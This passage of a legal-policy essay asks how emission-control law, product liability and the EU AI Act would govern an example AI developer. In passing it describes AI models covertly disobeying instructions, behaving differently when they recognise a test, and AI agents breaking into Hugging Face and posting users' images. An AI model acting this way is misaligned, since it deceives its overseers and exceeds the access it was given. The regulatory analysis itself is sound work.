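The conclusions on best available techniques usually give a range of emissions that plants achieve with those techniques in normal operation, averaged over a set period. The authority uses this range to set a limit in each plant's permit. It must not prescribe a particular technology, so operators can choose how to meet the limit.

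Suppose the range for a pollutant is 10 to 100 milligrams per cubic metre of waste gas. Under the 2010 text, an authority could set the limit at 100 for every plant, because that kept emissions within the range. The European Union's *Directive 2024/1785* (2024), which member states had to write into national law by July 2026, instead requires the authority to set the strictest limit that the particular plant can achieve, and the operator to analyse whether the plant could reach 10.

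The procedure is slow. The exchange of information for one document may take up to four years, and authorities then have another four years to update permits and make sure plants comply. The Commission aims to review each document every eight years. If no conclusions cover an activity, the authority consults the operator and determines the best available techniques itself, so the duty applies to a new industry even before there is a document for it.

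### Exceptions for cost and for new methods

An authority may grant a derogation, meaning a limit looser than the range, if the cost of compliance would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit. The disproportion must result from the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics, so an operator's lack of money is not a valid reason. The authority must publish its reasons and reassess the derogation at least every four years, and it may not grant one that would cause significant pollution.

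This test is narrower than the British one because it excuses only plants that differ from the rest of their sector. But the cost only has to be disproportionate, whereas HSE requires it to be grossly disproportionate.

The directive calls a novel technique "emerging" if it could, once developed commercially, protect the environment better than existing methods, or equally well at lower cost. Member states should encourage such techniques where appropriate, but operators do not have to adopt them.

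The authority may exempt a plant from the BAT rules for up to 30 months while its operator voluntarily tests an emerging technique. Afterwards the operator must either stop the test or perform at least as well as the established range. A 2024 amendment also lets authorities give a plant six years instead of four to meet new BAT conclusions if it aims for the cleaner levels that an emerging technique is expected to achieve. It also created an innovation centre to track how far such techniques have developed.

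### "Adequately demonstrated"

American law also bases limits on technology. Under the Clean Air Act, limits for new industrial plants must reflect the best system of emission reduction that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has found to be "adequately demonstrated", taking account of cost. In a 1973 case brought by cement manufacturers, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the EPA did not need to find a plant already using the system routinely. It could rely on fair projections for the plants the rule would govern, but not on speculation.

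Amendments in 1977 varied the duty according to local air quality. A new plant in an area with clean air had to use the "best available" technology, while one in an area that failed the national air quality standards had to meet the lowest achievable emission rate (Johnson, 2016, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*). Johnson credits these rules with spurring the development of commercial scrubbers, which remove around 90% of the sulphur from flue gas.

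In each of these rules, the limit depends on a technology that exists or is close at hand. A technology-forcing law instead sets the limit first, at a level no existing device can meet, and gives industry until a fixed date to invent one that can.

### The 1970 limits on car exhaust

The best-known example is the American law on car exhaust. Earlier statutes tied emission limits to what was feasible, and progress was slow. A cabinet secretary testified in 1967 that the state of the art had tended to "meander along" until regulation "gave it a good pull". In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls.

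On 31 December 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by at least 90% from the levels allowed in 1970, starting with the 1975 models. It allowed a single one-year postponement if a company showed that effective technology was not available and the EPA found that the industry had tried in good faith and that the delay was essential to the public interest. A National Academy of Sciences study also had to be consistent with postponement.

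Several carmakers applied in 1972. According to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the judgment of the same Washington appeals court, the EPA had data on about 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and nobody had driven any of them for 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply. The EPA refused to postpone anyway, because it predicted that the companies would succeed. Its basic formula was

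emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The outcome depended on the deterioration factor, the ratio of a car's emissions at 50,000 miles to its emissions at 4,000 miles. For Ford, the EPA used about 0.8, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor and 0.75 under the Academy's. The limit was 0.41, so the car would pass with the EPA's factor and fail with the Academy's. General Motors had barely tested the preferred type of catalytic converter, so the EPA combined the company's raw engine emissions with the efficiency of converters tried mainly on Fords to predict the performance of a car that did not exist.

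The court held that the EPA could count improvements that engineers were likely to make before production began, rejecting the carmakers' argument that "available" technology had to exist when they applied. But when a regulator relies on a prediction to override test results, it has to show that its method is reliable, and the EPA had not done so. The court distinguished "between prediction and prophecy" and sent the case back.

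It also compared the harm from the two possible mistakes. Wrongly postponing the limits would add a modest amount of pollution for a year, while wrongly refusing to postpone them could disrupt an industry on which one in seven American jobs depended. The judges were certain that the government would never use its power to shut the carmakers down. They expected it to relax the limits at the last moment instead, which would hurt the most diligent company. Ford, which was ahead of General Motors, could have been left selling cars that were more expensive and drove worse than its rivals'.

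Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but not with the method. He said he did not know enough about deterioration factors to judge the EPA's statistics, and would have required the agency to let opposing experts challenge its reasoning before it decided. Any court reviewing a forecast about AI alignment would face the same choice between judging the technical evidence itself and requiring a procedure that tests it.

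In April 1973 the EPA granted the one-year delay and set interim limits. The figures below come from its decision, which appears in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973).

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim national limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
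| Interim California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Limit Congress had set for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

The EPA expected most models to meet the national limit without a catalytic converter, but it set the California limit low enough to require one on every passenger car. Each manufacturer therefore had to learn to mass-produce converters. Because California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, a fault in the new parts could not stop the whole industry.

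After further delays, the original hydrocarbon limit applied to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Federal Exhaust Emission Certification Standards*. Congress had also wanted nitrogen oxides down to 0.4 grams per mile by 1976, but it relaxed the limit to 1.0, which applied from 1981. The 0.4 limit did not take effect until 1994. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* criticized missed standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement tied up in court.

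The law still achieved most of what Congress wanted. The limits in force by 1981 cut hydrocarbon emissions by 95% and carbon monoxide by 96%, compared with a car without controls. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that carmakers typically opposed such rules as too expensive or technically infeasible, but that the rules had only a slight effect on total new car sales. This is a reason to be cautious about any industry's own estimate of what a safety rule would cost.

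Congress could force this technology partly because it was nearly ready. Engineers understood the chemistry, and the one car that passed in 1972 showed that the limits were within reach. There has been no comparable demonstration for alignment.

### When the best technique is not good enough

An operator who uses the best available techniques usually gets a permit, even if the remaining pollution does some harm. The authority must grant one to any installation that complies with the directive.

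A plant must comply with environmental quality standards, which limit pollution in the surrounding air or water whatever the plant's techniques can achieve. If a factory with the best equipment would still cause a river to exceed its standard, Article 18 requires additional measures in the permit. Where no measure would be enough, the natural conclusion is to refuse the permit. Johnson describes a similar American case, *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), in which the Supreme Court accepted that a state could impose limits that a power company had no feasible way to meet, if the state needed them to achieve national air standards.

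A legislature can also require an industry to develop new technology by a deadline, as Congress did for car emissions. The industry keeps operating until then, so people keep breathing the pollution. Congress could accept that for smog, whose harm builds up over years, but the delay would be much harder to justify for the example developer's disaster.

British law sets no binding limit on catastrophic risk comparable to an environmental quality standard, since HSE's tolerability limit is only a policy. Without a binding limit, a BAT duty for AI would permit whatever level of risk the best developers had reached.

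### A reference document for alignment

If the EU ran the same procedure for advanced AI, developers, governments and public-interest groups would pool test results and cost data, and the reference document would describe the methods in use. These might include training on human feedback and written principles, deliberative alignment, classifiers that read a model's activations, and monitoring that can halt a training run. The document would also need cost figures, such as OpenAI's estimate that its monitoring adds 20% to computing costs.

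The "emission level" could be the share of runs in a specified test in which a model covertly disobeys. If developers using the best methods achieved between 0.5% and 3%, the example developer could have stopped training under the 2010 rules once its model reached 3%. The 2024 rules would require it to aim for the strict end of the range, 0.5%, which it has already reached. It would therefore comply, and the authority would have to grant its permit unless another rule prevented this.

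The status of the £200 million measure would depend on how far anyone had developed it:

- If researchers had tried it only on small models, it would be an emerging technique, and the company would not have to adopt it.
- If other developers had used it successfully at full scale and the sector could afford it, it would become one of the best available techniques. The company could not then escape by pointing to the cost of its own delay, which has nothing to do with location or technical characteristics.

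In the second case, BAT has an advantage over the British test. The company would not have to compare £200 million with half of an unknown chance of disaster, because the sector would already have decided whether the measure was worth its cost. The experts who drew up the document would still have to judge the measure's advantages, but they could rely on its measured effect on disobedience.

The definition of "available" also creates a difficulty, because a method that one laboratory keeps secret is not reasonably accessible to its rivals and so cannot set the standard for them. The laboratory may prefer to keep it secret. The EPA faced a similar problem in the 1970s. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, a court settlement of the 1969 conspiracy case barred carmakers from sharing their emissions research, so the agency used its own assessments and hearings to find out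 what was possible.

The delay would be harder to fix, because eight years can pass between the start of the information exchange and the last updated permit, and a developer would replace its model many times in that period. Meanwhile, an authority could set its own conditions, as it can for factories that no BAT conclusions cover, but it would need far more expertise than most permitting offices have.

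The directive also exempts research, development and the testing of new products. This exemption makes sense for a pilot plant that emits little, but it would be a serious gap for AI, since the OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September 2026 was still in training.

### Forcing alignment by a deadline

A legislature might instead copy the 1970 Act and order developers to cut covert disobedience by 95% from today's best level, to 0.025% of test runs, within five years. If developers asked for more time, the reasoning in International Harvester would favour them less. The court sided with the carmakers because wrongly refusing a postponement threatened more harm than wrongly granting one. With advanced AI, wrongly granting a postponement might allow a disaster, whereas wrongly refusing one would delay a product. A court that weighed the two errors in the same way could reasonably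 require the developer, not the regulator, to prove that its forecast was reliable.

The threat behind the deadline would also have to be credible. Carmakers could guess that nobody would close their factories, and AI companies might guess the same if enough of the economy depended on their models. A last-minute relaxation would again penalise the most careful developer, which would have accepted delays or a less capable model to comply.

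The greatest danger is that developers would meet the numerical standard without solving the underlying problem. A carmaker that cuts its tailpipe reading to 0.41 grams has made a cleaner car, at least if the test reflects ordinary driving, but a developer that trains hard against a particular test of disobedience may only teach its model to pass that test, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest.

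### What a meter cannot read

Emission limits depend on measurement. They apply at the point where the emissions leave the installation, and the authority ignores any dilution before that point. When it checks compliance, it may allow for measurement error, but by no more than the uncertainty of the measuring method. Covert disobedience by an AI model has no comparable point of measurement. Someone has to compare what the developer intended with what the model did, and the model may have hidden the difference.

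Tests can miss even a measurable pollutant. In 2015 the EPA found that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that fully activated the emission controls only when it detected the official test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars in ordinary traffic, which worked because exhaust gas is the same substance on a road as in a laboratory. An AI regulator could similarly study records of ordinary use, but it would find only the disobedience that its reviewers could recognise. Classifiers applied to a model's activations come closest to a portable meter, but they have the same limitation.

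Averages are also less informative for AI. BAT levels are averages for normal operation, which suits a pollutant whose harm grows roughly with the amount released. Almost all of the example developer's 5,000 disobedient acts a year might be harmless while one caused the disaster, and halving the average would not show whether that one act had become less likely. The directive itself covers explosions through a separate duty to prevent accidents and limit their consequences, rather than through emission levels.

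## The development-risks defence in product liability

An environmental permit sets out what a factory must do before anyone gets hurt, whereas product liability law determines who pays afterwards. The European Union's 1985 directive on defective products, Directive 85/374/EEC, imposes strict liability, meaning that a producer must compensate people injured by a defect in its product even if the producer took every possible care. The injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

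A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A gun that explodes when someone pulls the trigger is defective, but a gun is not defective merely because it can kill.

The directive followed the scandal over thalidomide, a sedative that harmed thousands of unborn children whose families then struggled to prove negligence. During some 15 years of negotiations, manufacturers lobbied for an exception and obtained it in Article 7(e). Under this development-risks defence, a producer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, did not make it possible to discover the defect. Victims therefore bear the losses from undiscoverable defects. Article 7(e) does not mention what a precaution would have cost or whether one existed.

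### Whose knowledge counts

Britain implemented the directive in its Consumer Protection Act 1987 but worded the defence differently. Under section 4(1)(e), the defence depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission took Britain to court, arguing that this wording turned strict liability back into negligence because a company could avoid liability by showing that it had taken the usual precautions of its industry.

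*Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (European Court of Justice, 1997) gave the defence a narrow meaning. The relevant knowledge is the most advanced that exists, whatever the industry's practices and safety standards, and the law presumes that the producer has it. The Commission still lost the case, because the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 required British courts to follow the Product Liability Directive and the Commission could not point to any British judgment that had failed to do so.

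The Court added that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general who advised the judges, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a journal that never leaves the region. He thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable for missing it. But he also thought that a single accessible opinion could defeat the defence, even if every other expert disagreed, because the manufacturer could no longer call the risk unforeseeable. Alignment researchers publish most of their warnings in English and free of charge, so few of those warnings would count as inaccessible.

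Secret research is harder to classify. In 2001 an English judge, Mr Justice Burton, suggested that unpublished work kept in a company's own laboratory might count as inaccessible knowledge. An AI developer might therefore have a defence if only a rival had found the defect and had not published the finding. The developer could hardly use the defence if its own staff had found the defect, since it would have to prove that discovery was impossible.

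A clean accident record does not help the producer either. In *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), an elastic strap on a baby's sleeping bag sprang back, and its buckle hit the baby's brother in the eye. Nobody had reported such an accident before, but the Court of Appeal rejected the development-risks defence because a simple test would have revealed the danger. An AI developer likewise could not rely on the fact that no model had yet caused a disaster.

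The producer also has to reconstruct what was scientifically known on a past date, which the law firm Hogan Lovells describes as very difficult. The defence seldom succeeds. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' associations, told the Commission in 2006 that few reported cases had relied on any of the exemptions in Article 7, and fewer still successfully.

### The infected blood

Burton made his remark about secret research in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), a High Court case concerning 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products since March 1988. According to the extracts in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, specialists had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, probably between 1% and 3% in Britain. The blood service did not begin screening for the virus until September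 1991.

The authority first argued that the blood was not defective, because the public could not legitimately expect the unattainable, only that the service had taken every reasonable precaution. Burton disagreed. Patients expected clean blood, and their doctors had not told them about the risk unless they asked. He refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the infection, how much prevention would have cost or how useful blood is to society. The directive was meant to spare victims an inquiry into the producer's conduct, which had taken up some 20 days of evidence in this case.

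The authority then relied on Article 7(e). It argued that the "defect" meant the infection in a particular bag, which it could not have discovered without a test. It also pointed out that, unlike a commercial producer, it could not withdraw blood from the market.

Burton held that the defect was the type of fault, and that the defence protects a producer only while that type is unknown. Once accessible knowledge reveals it, a producer who keeps supplying the product does so "at his own risk", even if nobody can tell which units are faulty. Burton reasoned that an exception to a law for compensating victims should be no wider than necessary. The authority's reading would have protected producers who knew that some of their products would injure people.

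### Disagreement over undetectable faults

Other European courts had faced the same problem. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a hairline crack. The factory had inspected its bottles seven times using the latest technology, but the court found the bottle defective and rejected the defence. In 1999 an Amsterdam court heard the case of a patient named Scholten, who had received blood infected with HIV. The donor had caught the virus too recently for the test to detect it, and the blood service put the chance of such an infection at one in a million. The court found the blood defective but accepted the defence.

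The Dutch result has some support in the wording of Article 7(e), because a company that cannot tell a bad unit from a good one has arguably not discovered the defect. Liability can also seem pointless when the producer could have done nothing more, but strict liability is not a penalty for carelessness. A producer that knows some of its units will injure people can raise its price, buy insurance, look for a test or stop selling, while the victims can do none of these things. This reasoning fits a software company better than a blood service that had to keep hospitals supplied.

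Burton's refusal to consider avoidability has been more controversial. Jane Stapleton, a leading scholar of product liability, had argued that the directive would rarely demand more than the law of negligence, because courts would end up asking what the producer should have done. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip, the judge called Burton's decision "monumental", according to vLex's *A v National Blood Authority and Another (No. 1)*, but declined to follow him on this point because he thought a court could consider whether the risk was avoidable in deciding whether a product was defective. An AI developer in England could use *Wilkes* to argue that nobody can legitimately expect a perfectly aligned model. If the court agreed, the developer would win without needing the development-risks defence.

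### Software in the 2024 directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither directive until a correction in May 2026.

| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Not mentioned | A product, even when a company supplies it over the internet |
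| Date for judging scientific knowledge | When the producer put the product into circulation | At launch or while the manufacturer still controls the product |
| Private data lost or corrupted | Not covered | Covered |
| Damage to private property | Only above €500 | From the first euro |
| National ceiling on a producer's total liability | Allowed | Forbidden |

The recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, treat a provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. They also state that a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

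The change in the date matters for AI because a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own computers therefore keeps control until it switches the model off. Suppose a developer launches a model in January, researchers publish a test in June that exposes a new form of deception, and the model causes an accident in September by deceiving someone in that way. Under the 1985 rule the court would look at what was known in January, and the defence might succeed, but under the new rule the June publication should defeat it.

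The recital on the defence refers only to the period of control, which counts against reading the "or" in Article 11(1)(e) as letting a developer choose to be judged by what was known at launch. That reading would also leave the added words with almost no effect. A developer that hands over a copy of its model and can no longer update it would be in a different position, because its control would end at that point.

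### Does the defence still apply to AI?

Some commentary says that the new directive withdraws the defence for software and AI. The text does not support this. Article 11(1) lists several exemptions from liability, and two of them are easy to confuse:

- Point (c) protects a company if the defect probably did not exist at launch or arose later.
- Point (e) is the development-risks defence, which protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect.

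Article 11(2) removes only the exemption in point (c), where the defect results from software, a missing safety update, a related digital service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that its model became dangerous after an update, but it can still try to prove that the danger was undiscoverable.

The recital about unexpected behaviour seems to rule out the defence, but it does not, because a recital cannot override an article. The two are compatible. A developer that knows its product may behave unexpectedly is liable for that behaviour, unless scientific knowledge could not have revealed the particular defect.

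The directive also makes it easier for victims to bring a case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume one if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The recitals give the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut each presumption.

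### National exceptions

Article 18 allows member states to exclude the development-risks defence in two ways. A state that already excluded it may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. By 2001 Luxembourg and Finland had excluded it altogether, and Spain had excluded it for food and medicines. A state may also introduce a new exclusion for specific categories of products if the measure is proportionate and serves the public interest, but it must first notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion. A government could use this power to make developers of advanced AI liable even for undiscoverable defects.

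Member states had until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive, and some were late. Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that the German parliament made one change to the government's draft, extending disclosure orders to third parties such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities. The old German statute allowed the development-risks defence for ordinary products, while a separate regime for medicines held manufacturers liable even for unknowable side effects. The directive lets that regime continue because it dates from before 1985. For software, Germany must allow the defence unless it adopts an exclusion under Article 18.

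Austria had finished consulting on a draft by 12 November but had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Spain was still at an early stage in late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so victims in a state that transposes it late may have to rely on the older national law, under which the status of software is uncertain.

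Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, gives anyone harmed by an AI system a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving such rules (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

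Because the United Kingdom has left the EU, it does not have to follow the new directive, and the 1987 Act remains in force. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation that proposes treating software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) says that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and that the final report should follow in late 2027. In the meantime, British companies that sell AI systems in the EU will be subject to the directive.

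### Two American answers

Some American courts have been stricter on manufacturers than European law, and others more lenient. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers and their families sued asbestos manufacturers for failing to warn them. The companies replied that the danger to insulation workers was unknown until the 1960s. The Supreme Court of New Jersey did not allow this defence. It reasoned that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, that liability encourages them to invest in safety research, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. The decision drew heavy criticism, and two years later the same court limited it to the circumstances of the case.

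The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law published in 1998, is more favourable to producers. Under the passage quoted in Burton, a product has a defective design if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. A victim of a misaligned model would usually have to identify a better way of building it. The claim could fail if no known method reliably aligns advanced AI, whereas under Burton's approach the lack of a solution is no excuse.

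### The example developer in court

Suppose the example developer sells access to its model in the EU after the new directive takes effect. The model covertly disobeys an instruction, the disaster follows and 10,000 people die. Their relatives sue, and a court would easily find that the model was less safe than the public was entitled to expect. The company raises the development-risks defence.

The company's best argument is that the defect should be defined narrowly. Researchers had described misalignment in general terms, but nobody had predicted that this model would act in this way in this situation. Similarly, doctors in 1980 knew that blood could transmit infections, but nobody could have discovered HIV in a bag of it. On this view, "misalignment" is as broad a term as "infection", and each new form should be assessed separately. The company could add that its tests caught what tests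 can catch, and that the Amsterdam court accepted the defence for a rare case that a good test missed.

The relatives would answer that covert disobedience is a specific fault that the company had observed and measured. The company knew that its model disobeyed covertly in 0.5% of test runs, much as the blood service knew that between 1% and 3% of donations carried hepatitis. The way the disobedience killed people may have been new, but the defect was the disobedience itself, which the company already knew about. The comparison with a bad unit of blood is also too favourable to the company, because at least 97% of the blood was safe, while every copy of the model has the same tendency to disobey.

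The relatives have the stronger case. Under Burton's reading, the defence fails once the type of fault is known, and the company knew of it before launch. Even a court that preferred the Amsterdam decision might hesitate to allow the defence, because in that case the service had screened out every donation that the test could identify as infected, whereas this company released a model that had failed some of its tests. The defence would be more plausible if the harm came from a kind of behaviour that no paper had described and no available test could reveal. Such harm is likely, because test conditions differ from actual use.

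The company might also publish its 0.5% figure and warn its customers. Burton accepted that a known risk may not make a product defective if the public understands and accepts it, as patients accept the side effects of a medicine. But most people who died in the disaster would never have used the model or accepted its risks. The European Union also states in the recitals that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and Article 15 prevents a company from excluding its liability by contract.

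### What liability leaves out

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used solely for work, and the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it for the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and neither could the ChatGPT users whose images agents posted online, unless those users had also suffered one of the listed harms. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A claim normally expires ten years after the product's launch.

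In 1986 the minister, Lord Lucas of Chilworth, told a peer that victims would keep their existing national remedies if the defence succeeded, including a buyer's contractual rights against the seller (Hansard, 1986). But a bystander has no contract with the developer, and a negligence claim would bring back the inquiry into the company's conduct that the directive was meant to avoid.

Nor does the directive require the example developer to take the £200 million measure. The company would owe compensation after a disaster whether it had taken the measure or not, so the law influences its decision only through the payments it expects to make. Suppose that courts awarded an average of £200,000 for each death. The disaster would cost the company £2 billion, and halving its yearly chance *p* would save

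5,000 × £200,000 × *p* = £1 billion × *p*

a year in expected compensation. The measure would pay for itself within a year only if the chance of disaster were at least 1 in 5. Under the British formula, the company would have to take it once the chance reached 1 in 500.

A company with less than £2 billion in assets and insurance would have even less reason to spend the money, because it could not pay the full amount. The directive lets member states compensate victims of an insolvent producer through a separate scheme, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

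## "State of the art" in the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a company may not sell a high-risk AI system in the European Union until the system meets a set of safety requirements, whereas product liability law decides who pays after an accident. Some high-risk systems are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as the lifts and medical devices covered by Annex I. Others have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing or protecting the electricity supply.

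These requirements do not apply yet, so no court has had occasion to interpret them. Annex III systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed the date six days before it arrived. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, the requirements will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance harder than expected.

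### The wording

The Act defines many terms but not "state of the art". Its rules for high-risk systems rely on that phrase and three other open-ended expressions.

| Provision | Wording | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8(1) | "generally acknowledged state of the art" | How providers meet all the requirements for high-risk systems |
| Article 9(5)(a) | "in as far as technically feasible" | How far providers must remove or reduce risks through design |
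| Article 9(5) | "acceptable" | The residual risk, both from each hazard and overall |
| Article 15(1) | "appropriate level" | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

The European Commission's *Article 8* and *Article 9* give the text as amended in July 2026. Older commentary often uses the numbering of the 2021 draft, where the rule on acceptable risk was Article 9(4).

Recital 64 also uses the phrase "state of the art", in calling for measures that are also proportionate and effective. Under Recital 65, providers should choose risk management measures in the light of the state of the art, and Recital 74 applies the phrase to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 25(4) uses it for contracts between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components.

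### What "generally acknowledged" means

People who write technical standards have a working definition of the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. It does not necessarily include research that is still experimental or technically immature. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) quote this definition in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* from the Commission's draft request for AI standards.

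The words "generally acknowledged" support the same reading, since a finding from one laboratory that nobody else has checked would hardly qualify. They also resemble the least demanding of the three German formulas, which is based on what most engineers accept. A provider of a high-risk system therefore has to keep up with settled knowledge but does not have to work at the research frontier.

The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules revised in 2022, treats references to the state of the art as a way of leaving room for technical progress. If an official standard falls behind the state of the art, the standards bodies may have to update it, or the Commission may withdraw recognition.

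In late 2026, training on human feedback, testing before release and monitoring in use would probably count as generally acknowledged methods of aligning a model. Classifiers that read a model's activations are harder to classify, because OpenAI uses them on a large scale but smaller companies may not. The training methods that AI agents found for Chen and colleagues are probably too new to count.

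Consolidated findings also include the known limits of these methods. It is well established that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a provider that treated good test results as proof of alignment would be ignoring part of the state of the art.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the definition leaves unclear whether standards must follow the state of the art or determine it, and whether the phrase calls for the highest level of precaution that current technology allows. For medical devices, they think it has come to mean something closer to current good practice in industry. If the same happened with AI, a provider could comply by doing what its competitors do, although a British court would not accept that as an excuse.

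Article 8(1) is also weaker than it may look, because providers only have to comply "taking into account" the state of the art, a phrase that sets no clear minimum or maximum. A provider could cite it to justify leaving out an experimental technique, while a regulator could reply that the provider was able to use the technique and that Article 9 requires whatever is technically feasible.

### Does cost count?

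Suppose the example developer builds its model into a system that protects a city's electricity grid from overload. The disaster would be a long blackout that kills 10,000 people. The £200 million measure is technically feasible, because the delay is a commercial obstacle. Whether Article 9 requires it depends on whether the provider may consider cost.

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats Article 9 as a European version of ALARP. On this reading, the developer could defend itself much as a British employer would, by proving gross disproportion.

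The opposing argument relies on the wording, which makes technical feasibility the limit and does not mention cost. EU legislators could have included cost, as they did when they defined "available" techniques in the Industrial Emissions Directive.

A dispute over medical devices is the closest precedent. EU law required manufacturers to reduce the risks of their devices "as far as possible", and most of them followed ISO 14971, an international standard on risk management. The standard treated the phrase as equivalent to ALARP, so manufacturers could weigh costs. They normally did not reduce risks of low probability and severity. The Commission objected in 2010, and a revised European version of the standard then required manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible, regardless of cost.

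Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that the bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew how far to reduce risk before selling a product. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced risk as far as possible. Cost therefore still influenced decisions under the strict rule, but its influence was harder to see.

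The current Medical Device Regulation defines reducing risk "as far as possible" as reducing it without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. So a manufacturer does not have to weaken an electrosurgical tool until it no longer cuts. But the definition does not mention the manufacturer's budget, so it does not clearly settle whether manufacturers may take cost into account when deciding how far to reduce risk.

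The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act copied "as far as possible" from medical device law but left out that law's definition of the phrase. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered this unworkable, because a developer can always add one more safeguard. Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" instead, and the final Act adopted it. Providers can therefore argue that the Commission's strict reading of the old phrase should not apply to the new one. The Act also kept "as far as possible" in Article 15(4), for systems that keep learning after sale and might be skewed by their own biased outputs, which suggests that the two phrases mean different things.

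The rest of the drafting history is mixed:

- Parliament wanted residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but "reasonably" did not survive.
- Parliament also wanted providers to weigh measures against the benefits of the system, and the final text omits this.
- The Council, which represents the member states, obtained a limit in Article 9(3), so that Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information.
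- Under Article 9(2)(d) the measures have to be "appropriate and targeted", which was Parliament's wording.

Cost is probably relevant under the final text. "Reasonably" and "appropriate" are hard to apply without considering it, and EU courts take proportionality into account when interpreting legislation. A purely technical test would also put no sensible limit on what the law could require. It is technically feasible, for example, to make a model refuse nearly every request, though this would make it almost useless.

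Article 9, however, does not set a ratio of gross disproportion. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommended ALARP in 2023 as a possible "third way" between the Commission's wording and Parliament's, which implies that they did not think "technically feasible" already meant ALARP. Teichmann's reading is a workable proposal for how courts should apply the Article, but the text does not require it.

Some scholars cite the Act's aim of supporting innovation in favour of a more lenient test, under which a provider could stop once the next measure cost more than it was worth. As in the British calculation, the £200 million measure only halves the yearly chance *p* of disaster, so it averts 5,000 × *p* expected deaths a year, worth £10 billion × *p* at £2 million each. The three readings therefore give very different answers for the example developer.

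| Reading of Article 9(5) | When the £200 million measure becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
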